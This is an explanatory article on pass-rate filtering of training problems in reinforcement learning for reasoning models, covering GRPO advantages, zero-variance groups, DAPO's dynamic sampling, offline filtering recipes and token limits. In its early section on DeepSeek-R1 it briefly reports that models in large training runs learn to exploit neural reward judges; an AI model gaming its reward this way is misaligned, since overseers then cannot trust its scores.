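# Pass-rate filtering of training problems in reinforcement learning, and how it shapes the behavior of reasoning models

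## How reasoning models are trained on problems with checkable answers

Pass-rate filtering removes training problems that a language model either solves on every attempt or fails on every attempt. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and an optimizer changes the model's parameters to make answers like the rewarded ones more likely. It is widely used to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they give a final answer. Developers usually justify filtering on grounds of efficiency, because the most common training algorithms get no learning signal from a problem whose attempts all score the same. But filtering also determines which problems the model gets feedback on, which could plausibly affect how it behaves on hard problems, including how long it keeps working, whether it guesses,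 and whether it ever states that it has no answer.

The training problems, called prompts, have answers that a program, called a verifier, can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a well-known example, the training of the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. For a mathematics problem, the verifier compares the model's final answer with a stored reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training set because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. It also avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning, since it had found that models in large training runs learn to exploit them.

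A verifier of this kind checks only the final answer, so it gives 0 to sound reasoning with a mistake in the last line and 1 to a lucky guess.

### One training step

Training repeats the same short cycle many thousands of times:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts, and the current model produces several complete attempts at each. One attempt, working included, is a rollout. The G rollouts for one prompt form a group.
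2. The verifier gives every rollout a reward.
3. The training program converts each reward into an advantage, a number for how much better or worse the rollout did than some baseline.
4. The optimizer changes the parameters so that the text of rollouts with a positive advantage becomes more likely and the text of rollouts with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

The attempts in a group differ because the program picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Researchers call the model in training a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses. Each prompt has a pass rate p, the probability that a rollout from the current policy is correct. Researchers estimate p from the share of correct rollouts in a sample.

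DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1, without any human-written reasoning examples. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt. A rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens (words or fragments of words) long, and later up to twice that. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating this text takes more computing resources than any other part of a step. This explains why developers care about rollouts that lead to no update.

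### The advantage in GRPO

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced a year earlier. Its baseline is the average reward of the group itself. For rollout i with reward r_i, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

where the standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group differ from one another.

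If one of the eight rollouts in a group is correct, the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct rollout gets (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. With four correct rollouts, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. With seven correct rollouts, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. (These figures use the population standard deviation. Software that divides by G − 1 when computing the variance would give +2.47 and −0.35 in the first case.) The scale of the rewards doesn't affect these values, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, scores answers +1 and −1, which gives the same results.

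So a rare success gets a much larger push than a common one. It doesn't follow that the group as a whole has more influence. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of the complete update for one prompt. Suppose k of G rollouts are correct, and write σ for the standard deviation of their rewards. Each correct rollout has the advantage (1 − k/G)/σ. Averaged over the group, the correct rollouts therefore contribute k(G − k)/(G²σ) times their mean direction, where "direction" is the change in parameters that would make a given rollout more likely. The incorrect ones contribute the same amount with the opposite sign. Since σ² equals k(G − k)/G², the factor reduces to σ itself:

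update = σ × (mean direction of correct rollouts − mean direction of incorrect rollouts)

In a group of eight rollouts, σ is 0.33 if one succeeds and 0.5 if four do. If the difference in direction is equally large in both cases, the group with four successes moves the policy about one and a half times as far. The result is exact for right-or-wrong rewards, but only for the first update on fresh rollouts and without the KL penalty explained below.

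GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out. A decisive check and a pointless detour in the same correct answer therefore get equal credit. Over many rollouts, training can still treat them differently if one appears more often in correct answers than the other does.

### When every attempt gets the same reward

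If all eight rollouts are correct, or all are incorrect, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *SCOPE-RL* that standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case. Such a group, called a zero-variance group, therefore has no reward-driven effect on the policy. Only mixed groups, which have at least one correct and one incorrect rollout, produce nonzero advantages. DAPO discards zero-variance groups during training and samples more prompts to replace them.

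How often a prompt yields a mixed group depends on its pass rate and on the group size. If the attempts are independent, all G are correct with probability p^G and all G are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. These two cases exclude each other, so

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Where Groups Split* that this probability peaks at p = 0.5 and rises with group size at any pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. The formula gives the following values.

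| Pass rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

At G = 8, a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time gives no signal in about two-thirds of groups. Training can get stuck in this region. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a model whose pass rate had fallen to 0.02. By the formula, about 85% of its groups would have zero variance.

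Such groups are common in ordinary training too. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with the results of 64 attempts at each by a small Llama model. At G = 8, they expect 44% of groups to have zero variance. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so assuming independence seems to introduce little error here. Ellison and colleagues found that in actual GRPO runs on about 17,000 mathematics problems, 46% of groups had mixed results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 53% for one with 4 billion. Okonkwo and colleagues also found that about half the groups in a randomly drawn batch have zero variance, and that this share grows as the policy improves.

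Eight attempts, even with the same result each time, can't prove that a problem is beyond the model or that the model has mastered it. A model with a pass rate of 0.1 on a problem will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, and even at a pass rate of 0.31 the chance is still about 5%. Ellison and colleagues account for this uncertainty by estimating the pass rate as 0.1 instead of 0 after four failures in four attempts. More attempts reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. Bay and Yearick count 11.2% of Big-Math as problems for which no group size would help, because the Llama model got either none or all of its 64 attempts right. But a model with a true pass rate of 0.01 would also fail 64 times in a row more often than not, so the real share of such problems is probably smaller. Filters that estimate pass rates in advance have the same error.

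The pass rate also changes during training. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stress in *LEEPS* that a prompt the current policy can't solve may become solvable later. Even a correct judgment that a prompt is too hard can therefore become outdated.

### PPO and the KL penalty

GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO's baseline comes from a second network, the value model, which predicts at each point in a rollout how much reward is still to come, so every token gets its own advantage. PPO also uses clipping to limit how far one batch can move the policy. With a typical setting, once a token in a successful rollout has become 20% more likely than when it was sampled, the update stops raising its probability. GRPO keeps clipping but drops the value model. According to *DeepSeekMath*, the value model is typically about as large as the policy and requires substantial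 extra memory and computation. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that predicting reward is inherently difficult in long reasoning, where the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, GRPO and its relatives get no training signal, but PPO still can, because its baseline doesn't depend on the other rollouts. If PPO's value model predicted a 30% chance of success and all eight rollouts fail, each did worse than predicted and gets a negative advantage on the whole. This effect should fade as the value model's predictions approach zero for a prompt the policy never solves.

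The KL penalty penalizes the policy for diverging from a reference model, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In language-model training, PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO includes it in the training objective as a separate term, so its advantages depend only on the verifier's rewards. In a run with a KL penalty, a zero-variance group therefore still contributes to the update through the penalty, even though the reward part is zero.

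The strength of the KL penalty varies. *DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient at 0.04, while DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Several later recipes have no KL penalty. *DAPO* removed it on the ground that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point anyway, and Wang and colleagues list the open model OLMo 3 and Mistral's Magistral among others that did the same. *DeepSeek-R1* also suggests that PPO's version of the penalty, which accumulates over the tokens of a response, could implicitly discourage long responses.

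### Persistence, giving up and refusal

Persistence means continuing to work on a problem after meeting difficulty, for example by trying a second approach after the first fails or returning to an earlier step that looks wrong. Length alone is a poor measure of persistence, since a long rollout may be mostly repetition. Premature giving up means stopping, guessing or declining on a problem that further work would probably have solved. This is harder to observe, because a researcher needs evidence of what further work would have achieved, for instance from longer rollouts on the same prompt. Refusal means stating that a problem cannot be answered, or that the model cannot solve it. It is not always a fault, because some questions have no answer. In discussions of safety, refusal instead means declining harmful requests. These definitions cover only what a model writes, not its effort or intention.

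R1-Zero is the best-known example of persistence growing under this kind of training. Its responses became steadily longer, with more reflection on earlier steps and more exploration of alternatives, and at one stage its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. During the run, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, went from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of the growth in length came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum length of a rollout late in the run, at which point both length and accuracy jumped. DeepSeek also didn't compare different selections of prompts, so the run provides evidence that rewarding correct answers can strengthen persistence, but little evidence about the effects of filters.

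A filter might affect these behaviors because of how they are rewarded. A verifier typically doesn't score any of them separately. Ellison and colleagues, for example, count a rollout without a final answer as incorrect, so a refusal that leaves the answer blank and a confident error both get a reward of 0. GRPO then computes each rollout's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the rest of the group. Suppose one rollout in eight reaches the right answer after a long recheck. Its advantage is +2.65, and rechecking becomes more likely. A rollout that stopped after three lines gets −0.38, and so does a refusal. If all eight fail, they all get an advantage of zero, so the reward doesn't make any of these behaviors more likely than the others.

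A filter that keeps prompts with mixed outcomes therefore concentrates feedback on problems the model already solves some of the time. The model's behavior on the removed problems can still change, but only through what it learns elsewhere. Training strengthens whichever habits produce the correct answers on the remaining prompts, whether patient checking or lucky guessing, and pass rates alone don't determine which habits those are.

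## Dynamic sampling during training

Dynamic sampling replaces zero-variance groups during training. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced it under this name in *DAPO* in March 2025, and Wang and colleagues describe versions of it in OLMo 3 and Magistral.

### How DAPO fills a batch

The DAPO team trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. A full batch holds 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and the program fills it as follows:

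1. It draws prompts from the training set and generates 16 rollouts for each with the current policy.
2. The verifier checks every final answer.
3. The program discards every prompt whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect, and puts the others in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds too few prompts, the program returns to step 1 and draws more. The policy doesn't change in the meantime.
5. Once the buffer is full, the program computes the advantages, and the optimizer updates the policy in 16 smaller steps.

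A discarded prompt stays in the training set, so it can still contribute if the program samples it again later in the run. The discarded rollouts are wasted, although some other methods use them.

*DAPO* justifies the procedure mainly by the share of prompts that the model always solves, which kept rising during training. Without refilling, fewer and fewer prompts contribute to each update, and the update becomes noisier. Xu and Ding (2025) measured a similar trend in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the English part of DAPO's dataset, with eight rollouts per prompt and access to a Python interpreter. The share of rollouts in zero-variance groups rose from roughly 60% to over 80%, so by the end fewer than one rollout in five affected the update through the reward.

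DAPO's filter counts correct answers and doesn't compare rewards, but DAPO also deducts reward from rollouts longer than 16,384 tokens. If all 16 answers to a problem are correct but a few are too long, the rewards differ and GRPO would compute nonzero advantages. The rule, as *DAPO* states it, still discards this group, so the length penalty never affects groups in which every answer is correct.

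The team tested its changes to GRPO by adding them one at a time and measuring accuracy on AIME 2024:

| Configuration | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring rollouts cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + looser upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token in the batch | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest single gain, 8 points on AIME 2024. The team added the changes in only one order, with dynamic sampling last, so this gain measures its effect on a recipe that already had the other four. AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, so 8 points correspond to between two and three of them. With one result per configuration, it's hard to tell how much of the gain another training run would reproduce.

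### The cost of discarded groups

The amount of extra generation depends on q, the average probability that a prompt in the training set yields a mixed group. The program keeps only mixed groups, so it generates an average of 1/q groups for each one it keeps.

Suppose half the problems in a training set have a pass rate of 0.5 and half have a pass rate of 0.02. With eight attempts per group, 99% of groups from the first half and 15% from the second contain both correct and incorrect answers. On average, 57% of groups are mixed, so the program generates 1.75 groups for each one it keeps. At the mixed shares of 46% and 53% that Ellison and colleagues observed in real runs, it would generate 2.2 and 1.9. At the end of Xu and Ding's GRPO run, more than 80% of groups were uniform, so it would have generated more than 5. Dynamic sampling therefore tends to require more generation per group kept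 as the model masters its training set.

Xu and Ding themselves give a different formula. They describe dynamic sampling as generating further rollouts for the same prompt until at least one is correct and at least one is incorrect. With probability p the first rollout is correct, and the first failure then takes another 1/(1 − p) attempts on average. With probability 1 − p it is incorrect, and the first success takes another 1/p. The expected number of rollouts is

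E[N] = p × (1 + 1/(1 − p)) + (1 − p) × (1 + 1/p) = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

This gives 3 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.5, about 10 at 0.1 and 100 at 0.01. The program would run forever on a problem the model can never solve.

The derivation is correct, but it doesn't describe DAPO, which generates one group for a prompt and draws a new prompt if the results are uniform. An impossible problem therefore uses 16 rollouts each time it is drawn. In the example above, DAPO generates an average of 1.75 groups of eight for each mixed group it gets. Staying with each prompt until it produced a mixed group would take 3.9. DAPO saves rollouts by replacing extreme problems after one uniform group, which also makes them rarer in the training batches. Problems with a pass rate of 0.02 make up half of the training set in the example but only 13% of the groups that reach the optimizer.

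Experiments with a fixed number of updates roughly agree with the 1/q estimate. Liang and colleagues compared plain GRPO with dynamic sampling on two Qwen2.5-Math models, using groups of eight. Dynamic sampling generated 2.2 times as many rollouts for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.1 times as many for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training time increased less, to about 1.5 and 1.4 times as long respectively, because the extra rollouts don't add policy updates.

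*DAPO*, by contrast, reports that dynamic sampling didn't significantly affect overall training time, for two reasons. First, when a system waits for every rollout to finish, the longest ones determine most of the generation time, so extra rollouts may add little time. Second, the model needed fewer updates to reach the same accuracy. The second reason doesn't apply when the number of updates is fixed, and Liang and colleagues' comparison didn't support it, since dynamic sampling performed worse than plain GRPO with the same number of rollouts. Whether dynamic sampling saves time therefore seems to depend on the hardware setup and on how much faster the model learns per update.

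Xu and Ding also point out that results can be misread because reports on dynamic sampling usually count updates as "steps", while the number of sampling rounds can be several times higher. *DAPO* counts updates in this way when it reports beating a comparable DeepSeek model with half the training steps.

### Cheaper ways to avoid zero-variance groups

*SRPO* (Kuaishou Kwaipilot Team, 2025) describes a filter that needs no extra rollouts. It records the results for every prompt during each pass through the training data, and at the end of the pass it removes the prompts whose rollouts were all correct. It keeps the prompts whose rollouts were all incorrect, because the improved policy may solve some of them on the next pass. These prompts use up rollouts in the meantime.

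The Kwaipilot team trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and programming with this method and reached 50.0 on AIME 2024 and 41.6 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. A version with the same two-stage training plan but no filter scored 44.3 and 38.7. The gap suggests that the filter helped, but the team reports the two results in separate comparisons, so differences in training length or other settings could explain part of it.

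Another approach is to predict a prompt's difficulty before generating any responses. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (DEPO; Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small language model that reads the problem and estimates the policy's pass rate. This estimator is trained on the rollouts that training already produces. DEPO filters no prompts for the first 100 steps while the estimator learns, then skips those with a predicted pass rate outside 0.2 to 0.8, which were about 41% of candidates.

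Unlike DAPO's filter, a filter that relies on prediction can wrongly skip a problem without testing it. The estimator uses only the problem's text. If it rates a solvable problem as impossible, the program generates no rollouts for that problem, so only results on other problems can change the estimate. When Zhao and colleagues made the filter more aggressive, accuracy rose at first and then fell, which they attribute to the loss of useful prompts.

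LEEPS, the method of Liang and colleagues, reserves part of each batch for uncertain prompts, which are either new or had a uniform latest group. The other prompts are those whose latest group was mixed. LEEPS estimates an uncertain prompt's pass rate from the results of problems that the model represents similarly internally. It then adjusts the proportions of the two kinds of prompts in the batch so that about 90% of groups should be mixed. A prompt that the model failed on every attempt can therefore return, especially if the model has begun to solve similar problems.

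The table compares both methods with plain GRPO and dynamic sampling. Each score is an average over several mathematics tests, and the two studies used different sets of tests.

| Study and model | Measure | Plain GRPO | Dynamic sampling | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 1.5B | Score | 37.0 | 38.0 | 39.2 |
| | Rollouts | 573,000 | 1,260,000 | 573,000 |
| | Hours | 6.8 | 10.4 | 6.8 |
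| Liang and colleagues, 7B | Score | 45.2 | 45.6 | 47.5 |
| | Rollouts | 369,000 | 768,000 | 369,000 |
| | Hours | 12.1 | 16.4 | 12.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 1.5B | Score | 37.9 | 39.8 | 39.4 |
| | GPU-hours | 528 | 905 | 530 |

Zhao and colleagues tested dynamic sampling as part of the full DAPO recipe, so DAPO's other changes may account for some or all of the lead over GRPO. When they kept those changes but replaced dynamic sampling with DEPO's filter, the model scored 40.3 with less compute. For a 7B model, DEPO's gains over GRPO ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 points. The gains were smallest on DAPO's own dataset, where most problems were already suitably difficult for that model.

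Prediction therefore seems to give at least most of the benefit of dynamic sampling without the extra rollouts. Liang and colleagues also found that dynamic sampling produced the highest share of mixed groups but a smaller share of groups with success rates between 0.3 and 0.7 than their own method. They suggest that this partly explains dynamic sampling's lower scores. If so, scores depend on which mixed groups remain as well as on removing uniform ones.

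### Keeping only problems of middling difficulty

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea most directly by comparing thresholds in otherwise similar runs. They also gave a theoretical argument for preferring pass rates near 0.5.

The argument concerns how much the policy could still change on a given prompt. With a KL penalty of strength β, there is an ideal policy that makes the best trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the initial model. Bae and colleagues measure the KL divergence between the initial and the ideal policy and derive the bound

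KL divergence ≥ p(1 − p)/(2β²)

The right-hand side is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. At these extremes, every response the model can produce earns the same reward, so the ideal policy is the initial one.

However, the proof assumes that 1/β is much smaller than 1, which means a far stronger KL penalty than is typical. Bae and colleagues also give the exact value of the divergence, which is log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β. With β = 0.04, the setting in *DeepSeekMath*, and a pass rate of 0.5, this is about 11.8, while the supposed lower bound is 78. The exact value is higher for rarely solved problems and peaks at about 20.8 near p = 0.04. So under a weak penalty the model has most to gain from problems it seldom solves, and the bound doesn't justify preferring problems with intermediate pass rates. A better reason to prefer them is that GRPO's update for one prompt tends to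 be largest when half the rollouts are correct.

The experiments by Bae and colleagues don't depend on the bound. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,107 worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, after which it averaged 20.2 on five mathematics tests. They then ran GRPO for 256 steps, each with 16 prompts and a group of 16 rollouts per prompt. In the filtered runs, the program generated groups until it had 16 whose share of correct rollouts fell within the chosen limits. For example, a filter from 0.3 to 0.7 keeps groups with 5 to 11 correct rollouts.

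| Groups kept, by share of correct rollouts | Average score |
|---|---|
| All groups (plain GRPO) | 26.3 |
| Above 0 and below 1 (only uniform groups dropped) | 27.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |
| Above 0 | 24.9 |
| Above 0.2 | 25.9 |
| Above 0.4 | 23.8 |
| Below 1 | 24.2 |
| Below 0.8 | 24.8 |
| Below 0.6 | 25.8 |

Dropping uniform groups alone raised the average by 1 point, while the best band filter raised it by 3.8, so most of the improvement came from discarding groups that would have produced a reward signal. These include every group with only one correct rollout out of 16. That rollout's GRPO advantage would have been +3.87, the largest possible in a group of that size.

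The pattern was similar for Qwen2.5-7B. Plain GRPO scored 39.6, dropping uniform groups gave 39.9, and the band from 0.3 to 0.7 gave 41.8. These results and the gains of 1.0 and 0.4 points that Liang and colleagues got from dynamic sampling make the benefit of removing uniform groups look small. *DAPO* is the exception, with a gain of 8 points, but it used a larger model and reports only AIME 2024, where scores can move much more than an average across tests does. In Liang and colleagues' 7B experiment, dynamic sampling raised the AIME 2024 score by 4.8 points but lowered another test's score by 2.6.

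All six one-sided filters did worse than no filter, which is harder to explain. Bae and colleagues argue that training needs a balance between rewarding good attempts and penalizing bad ones. This could explain why dropping mixed groups from one end of the range hurts performance. But a filter that drops only always-solved prompts makes room for more mixed groups without changing the proportions among them, and it still scored 2.1 points below plain GRPO. That result is also hard to reconcile with *SRPO*, whose filter removes the same prompts.

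Chance may be part of the answer, because each model attempted each of the 30 AIME problems only once, and a single problem moves the five-test average by about 0.7 points. The reward is another possible cause. Bae and colleagues added up to one point for correct formatting and one for keeping to English, so a group with 16 correct answers could still have unequal rewards and affect the policy. Either way, differences of one or two points in these results are weak evidence. The steady rise from 26.3 to about 30 as the band narrows is more convincing because it appears across several settings and also in the 7B model.

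Narrow bands, however, discard many rollouts. Even a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.5 yields 7 to 9 correct rollouts out of 16 only 55% of the time, so the band from 0.4 to 0.6 rejects nearly half of the groups from ideal problems. Training with this band overtook plain GRPO's best result in less than half as many updates, but it needed so many additional rollouts that training took much longer overall. Wider bands kept more of their advantage when Bae and colleagues measured progress in hours.

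The gains also varied with the difficulty of the test problems. On MATH500, where problems range from level 1 to level 5, the band from 0.3 to 0.7 raised accuracy over plain GRPO from 71% to 79% at level 3 and from 48% to 55% at level 4. At level 5 it rose only from 31% to 32%, and at level 1 it fell from 88% to 84%. Accuracy alone can't establish whether training on problems of middling difficulty makes a model give up too early on the hardest ones, and Bae and colleagues didn't measure how often their models guessed, rechecked a step or stopped early. *DAPO* describes a model that began to re-examine its earlier steps as training went on, but that model was trained with the complete recipe, and the paper gives no matching observations from a run without dynamic sampling.

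### Filtering during training compared with filtering in advance

Bae and colleagues also tested whether the same selection works when done only once, before training starts. They kept problems with pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8, estimated with either the 3B model before reinforcement learning or a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In some runs they also ordered the selected problems by difficulty.

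| Selection with a 0.2 to 0.8 band | Average score |
|---|---|
| During training | 29.8 |
| In advance, estimated with the stronger model | 28.4 |
| In advance, with the stronger model, ordered by difficulty | 27.8 |
| In advance, with the initial model, ordered by difficulty | 26.7 |
| In advance, estimated with the initial model | 26.3 |

Selecting problems with the initial model gave the same average as no filter. An estimate from the model in training goes out of date as the model improves. Bae and colleagues checked this by giving the batches that the filter had selected during training to other versions of the model. The model in training failed about half of its attempts throughout, but the batches became harder and harder for the initial model. Many of the problems that were useful late in the run would therefore have looked too difficult at the start.

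This may also explain why the stronger model was better for estimating difficulty. The selected problems were easier for it than for the initial model but harder than for the fully trained model, so its ability was between theirs, and its estimates probably suited more of the training run.

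## Pass-rate filtering before training

Offline filtering selects the training problems once, before reinforcement learning starts. It usually works as follows:

1. The developers choose a scoring model. This can be the model they are about to train, or a weaker or stronger one.
2. The scoring model attempts every problem k times, which gives an estimated pass rate.
3. The developers remove the problems whose estimates fall outside their thresholds and train on the rest.

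With eight attempts per problem, the estimated pass rate has only nine possible values, so a pass-rate threshold is equivalent to a limit on the number of correct attempts. For example, a rule that removes problems with pass rates above 62.5% removes those with six or more correct attempts.

Scoring can take a lot of computation, though the amount doesn't depend on how long training lasts. For its Magistral models, the French company Mistral had about 501,000 mathematics problems in a suitable format. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the company sampled 16 solutions to each, about 8 million in total, and later scored the whole set again with a better model. After filtering, 38,000 problems remained.

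### Published recipes

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, reports that many developers keep problems with pass rates between 20% and 80%. It lists MiMo, Phi-4 and INTELLECT-2 among the models trained on problems filtered in advance. Individual reports vary more. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), from the company Prime Intellect, and *Omni-AutoThink* (2025), about a model for text, images and audio, describe removing both the easiest and the hardest problems. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, and *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describe removing only easy problems before training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), about a programming model, gives no pass-rate threshold.

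| Report | Scoring model | Attempts | Problems removed | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *INTELLECT-2*, trial run | The 7B model to be trained | 8 | Below 12.5% or above 50% | Left out of the training set |
| *Magistral*, mathematics | Mistral Large 2, then a 24B model after reinforcement learning | 16 with each model | Never solved, or solved at a high rate (no figure) | Some return in later stages |
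| *Olmo 3*, 7B | The model to be trained | 8 | Above 62.5% | Left out of the training set |
| Senghaas and colleagues | Two 4B Qwen3 models | 8 for mathematics and code, 16 for science and logic | Too easy (no figure) | Left out at various stages |
| *Omni-AutoThink* | The model to be trained | 8 | 0% or 100% | Left out of the training set |
| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | None | None | None by pass rate | Every problem is used only once |

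None of these recipes uses the 20% to 80% range. They differ mainly in how they treat problems that the scoring model never solves. Three remove them, and the others have no lower limit. Even without a lower limit, such problems may have little influence. The Olmo team also drops zero-variance groups during training, and it halved the number of problems in eight task types that were especially hard for its model.

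Some developers combine both kinds of filter. Senghaas and colleagues discard uniform groups during training and stop sampling any problem that the model has solved on every attempt. They also sort problems into easy, normal and hard pools by observed solve rate, and can adjust how many they draw from each. Cursor instead samples harder tasks more often in later stages of training, judging difficulty by the number of turns and thinking tokens in the model's rollouts.

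*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule that uses two scoring models to filter questions that require web searches. The rule keeps a question if the strong model's solve rate is at least 12.5 percentage points above the weak model's, or if the weak model never solves it. A gap suggests that skill matters for the question. Taken literally, though, the rule also keeps questions that both models always fail.

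Few of these reports test whether their filter helped. The INTELLECT-2 team did, using a 7B model and a mathematics dataset. The average reward barely rose when the model trained on every problem, but it rose clearly when the model trained only on problems solved one to four times in eight attempts. However, each run's reward was measured on its own training problems, and a set without easy problems leaves more room for improvement. The trial therefore gives some support to filtering but does not show how much better the model became at new problems.

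### The choice of scoring model

A pass rate depends on both the problem and the model. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) sorts problems by the results of several models, and one category contains problems that a 1.5B model never solves and a 7B model always solves. A two-sided filter would remove these problems as too hard if the 1.5B model scored them and as too easy if the 7B model did. They might still suit a model of intermediate ability very well.

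Mistral scored its problems twice because its first scorer, Mistral Large 2, would probably have rejected many difficult but solvable problems. Mistral trained a 24B model on the problems that passed the first filter, used that model to score the entire original set again, and removed the easiest problems and those still unsolved.

A weak scorer does less damage if the filter has only an upper limit. A problem that a 4B model solves every time is unlikely to teach a much larger model anything, so Senghaas and colleagues probably lost little by using 4B scorers for a model with 106 billion parameters. A lower limit, however, can remove the problems that only the larger model could solve. The INTELLECT-2 team used its 7B scorer to select problems for a 32B model but didn't restate the thresholds for that run in its report. When the Olmo team trained a 32B model, it reused the problems selected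 for its 7B model to save time and computing power, and otherwise relied on dynamic sampling.

An estimated pass rate of zero can also come from an error in the answer key or the verifier. Mistral removed problems on which most of the sampled answers agreed with each other but not with the reference answer, since the reference was then likely to be wrong. Senghaas and colleagues found that their rule-based verifier rejected a noticeable share of correct answers, so they had a second model recheck every answer marked wrong. Such errors are a good reason to inspect problems that no model solves and may justify removing some, but they don't show that the rest are useless.

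### Too few attempts

If a problem's true pass rate is 0.05, the model fails all eight attempts 66% of the time, so a filter that removes problems with no successes would usually discard it. But with 16 rollouts per prompt in training, the same problem would produce both successes and failures more than half the time.

The same calculation works for any threshold. The table gives the probability that each of three published rules keeps a problem, assuming eight independent attempts.

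| True pass rate | Remove 0% and 100% | Keep 12.5% to 50% | Remove above 62.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 34% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 83% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 99% | 63% | 86% |
| 0.70 | 94% | 19% | 45% |
| 0.90 | 57% | under 1% | 4% |

The errors occur near every threshold. The range used in the INTELLECT-2 trial rejects more than a third of problems with a true pass rate of 0.5, where GRPO's update tends to be largest, because the model happens to solve many of them five times or more. A mistake in a single filter before training lasts for the whole run, unlike a mistake in dynamic sampling.

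More attempts per problem give a more precise estimate of its pass rate but require more compute. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), a study of how the length of reasoning relates to accuracy, uses 64 attempts per question to get a stable estimate of difficulty. Increasing the number of attempts from eight to 64 reduces the standard error from 0.18 to 0.06 at a pass rate of 0.5. It also reduces the chance that the model never solves a problem with a pass rate of 0.05 from 66% to 4%. Developers could avoid most of the extra compute by making additional attempts only at problems the model failed to solve in the first eight.

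### The token limit

A rollout that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as a failure, so the pass-rate estimate also depends on the scoring model's token limit. The effect can be large. In *Shorter but not Worse*, Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) trained a 4B Qwen3 reasoning model that initially solved about 33% of the AIME 2025 problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 42,000, the same initial model solved 73%, and its answers averaged about 21,000 tokens.

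They also checked how the token limit affected their training data. With 16 attempts per problem and the 16,000-token limit, many problems had a pass rate of zero. When they raised the limit to 42,000 tokens for 256 of these problems, some became solvable. They don't give the exact share. They call it significant in the main text, but in the appendix they describe a small group with higher pass rates and a large majority that stayed at or near zero.

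New attempts alone might have produced some of these successes, even without the higher limit. Bounhar and colleagues don't report a second round at 16,000 tokens, which would measure this effect. But luck is a poor explanation for the problems that reached high pass rates, because a model with a true pass rate of 0.5 on a problem would fail it 16 times in a row only about once in 65,000 cases. Bounhar and colleagues concluded that unsolved problems were worth keeping, and they removed only those that the model always solved.

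This error is more worrying than sampling noise because it mainly affects problems that take a lot of work. A filter with a tight token limit can therefore remove the problems on which a model would be rewarded for persisting. This follows from how the filter works, but Bounhar and colleagues didn't test it by training comparable models with and without these problems.

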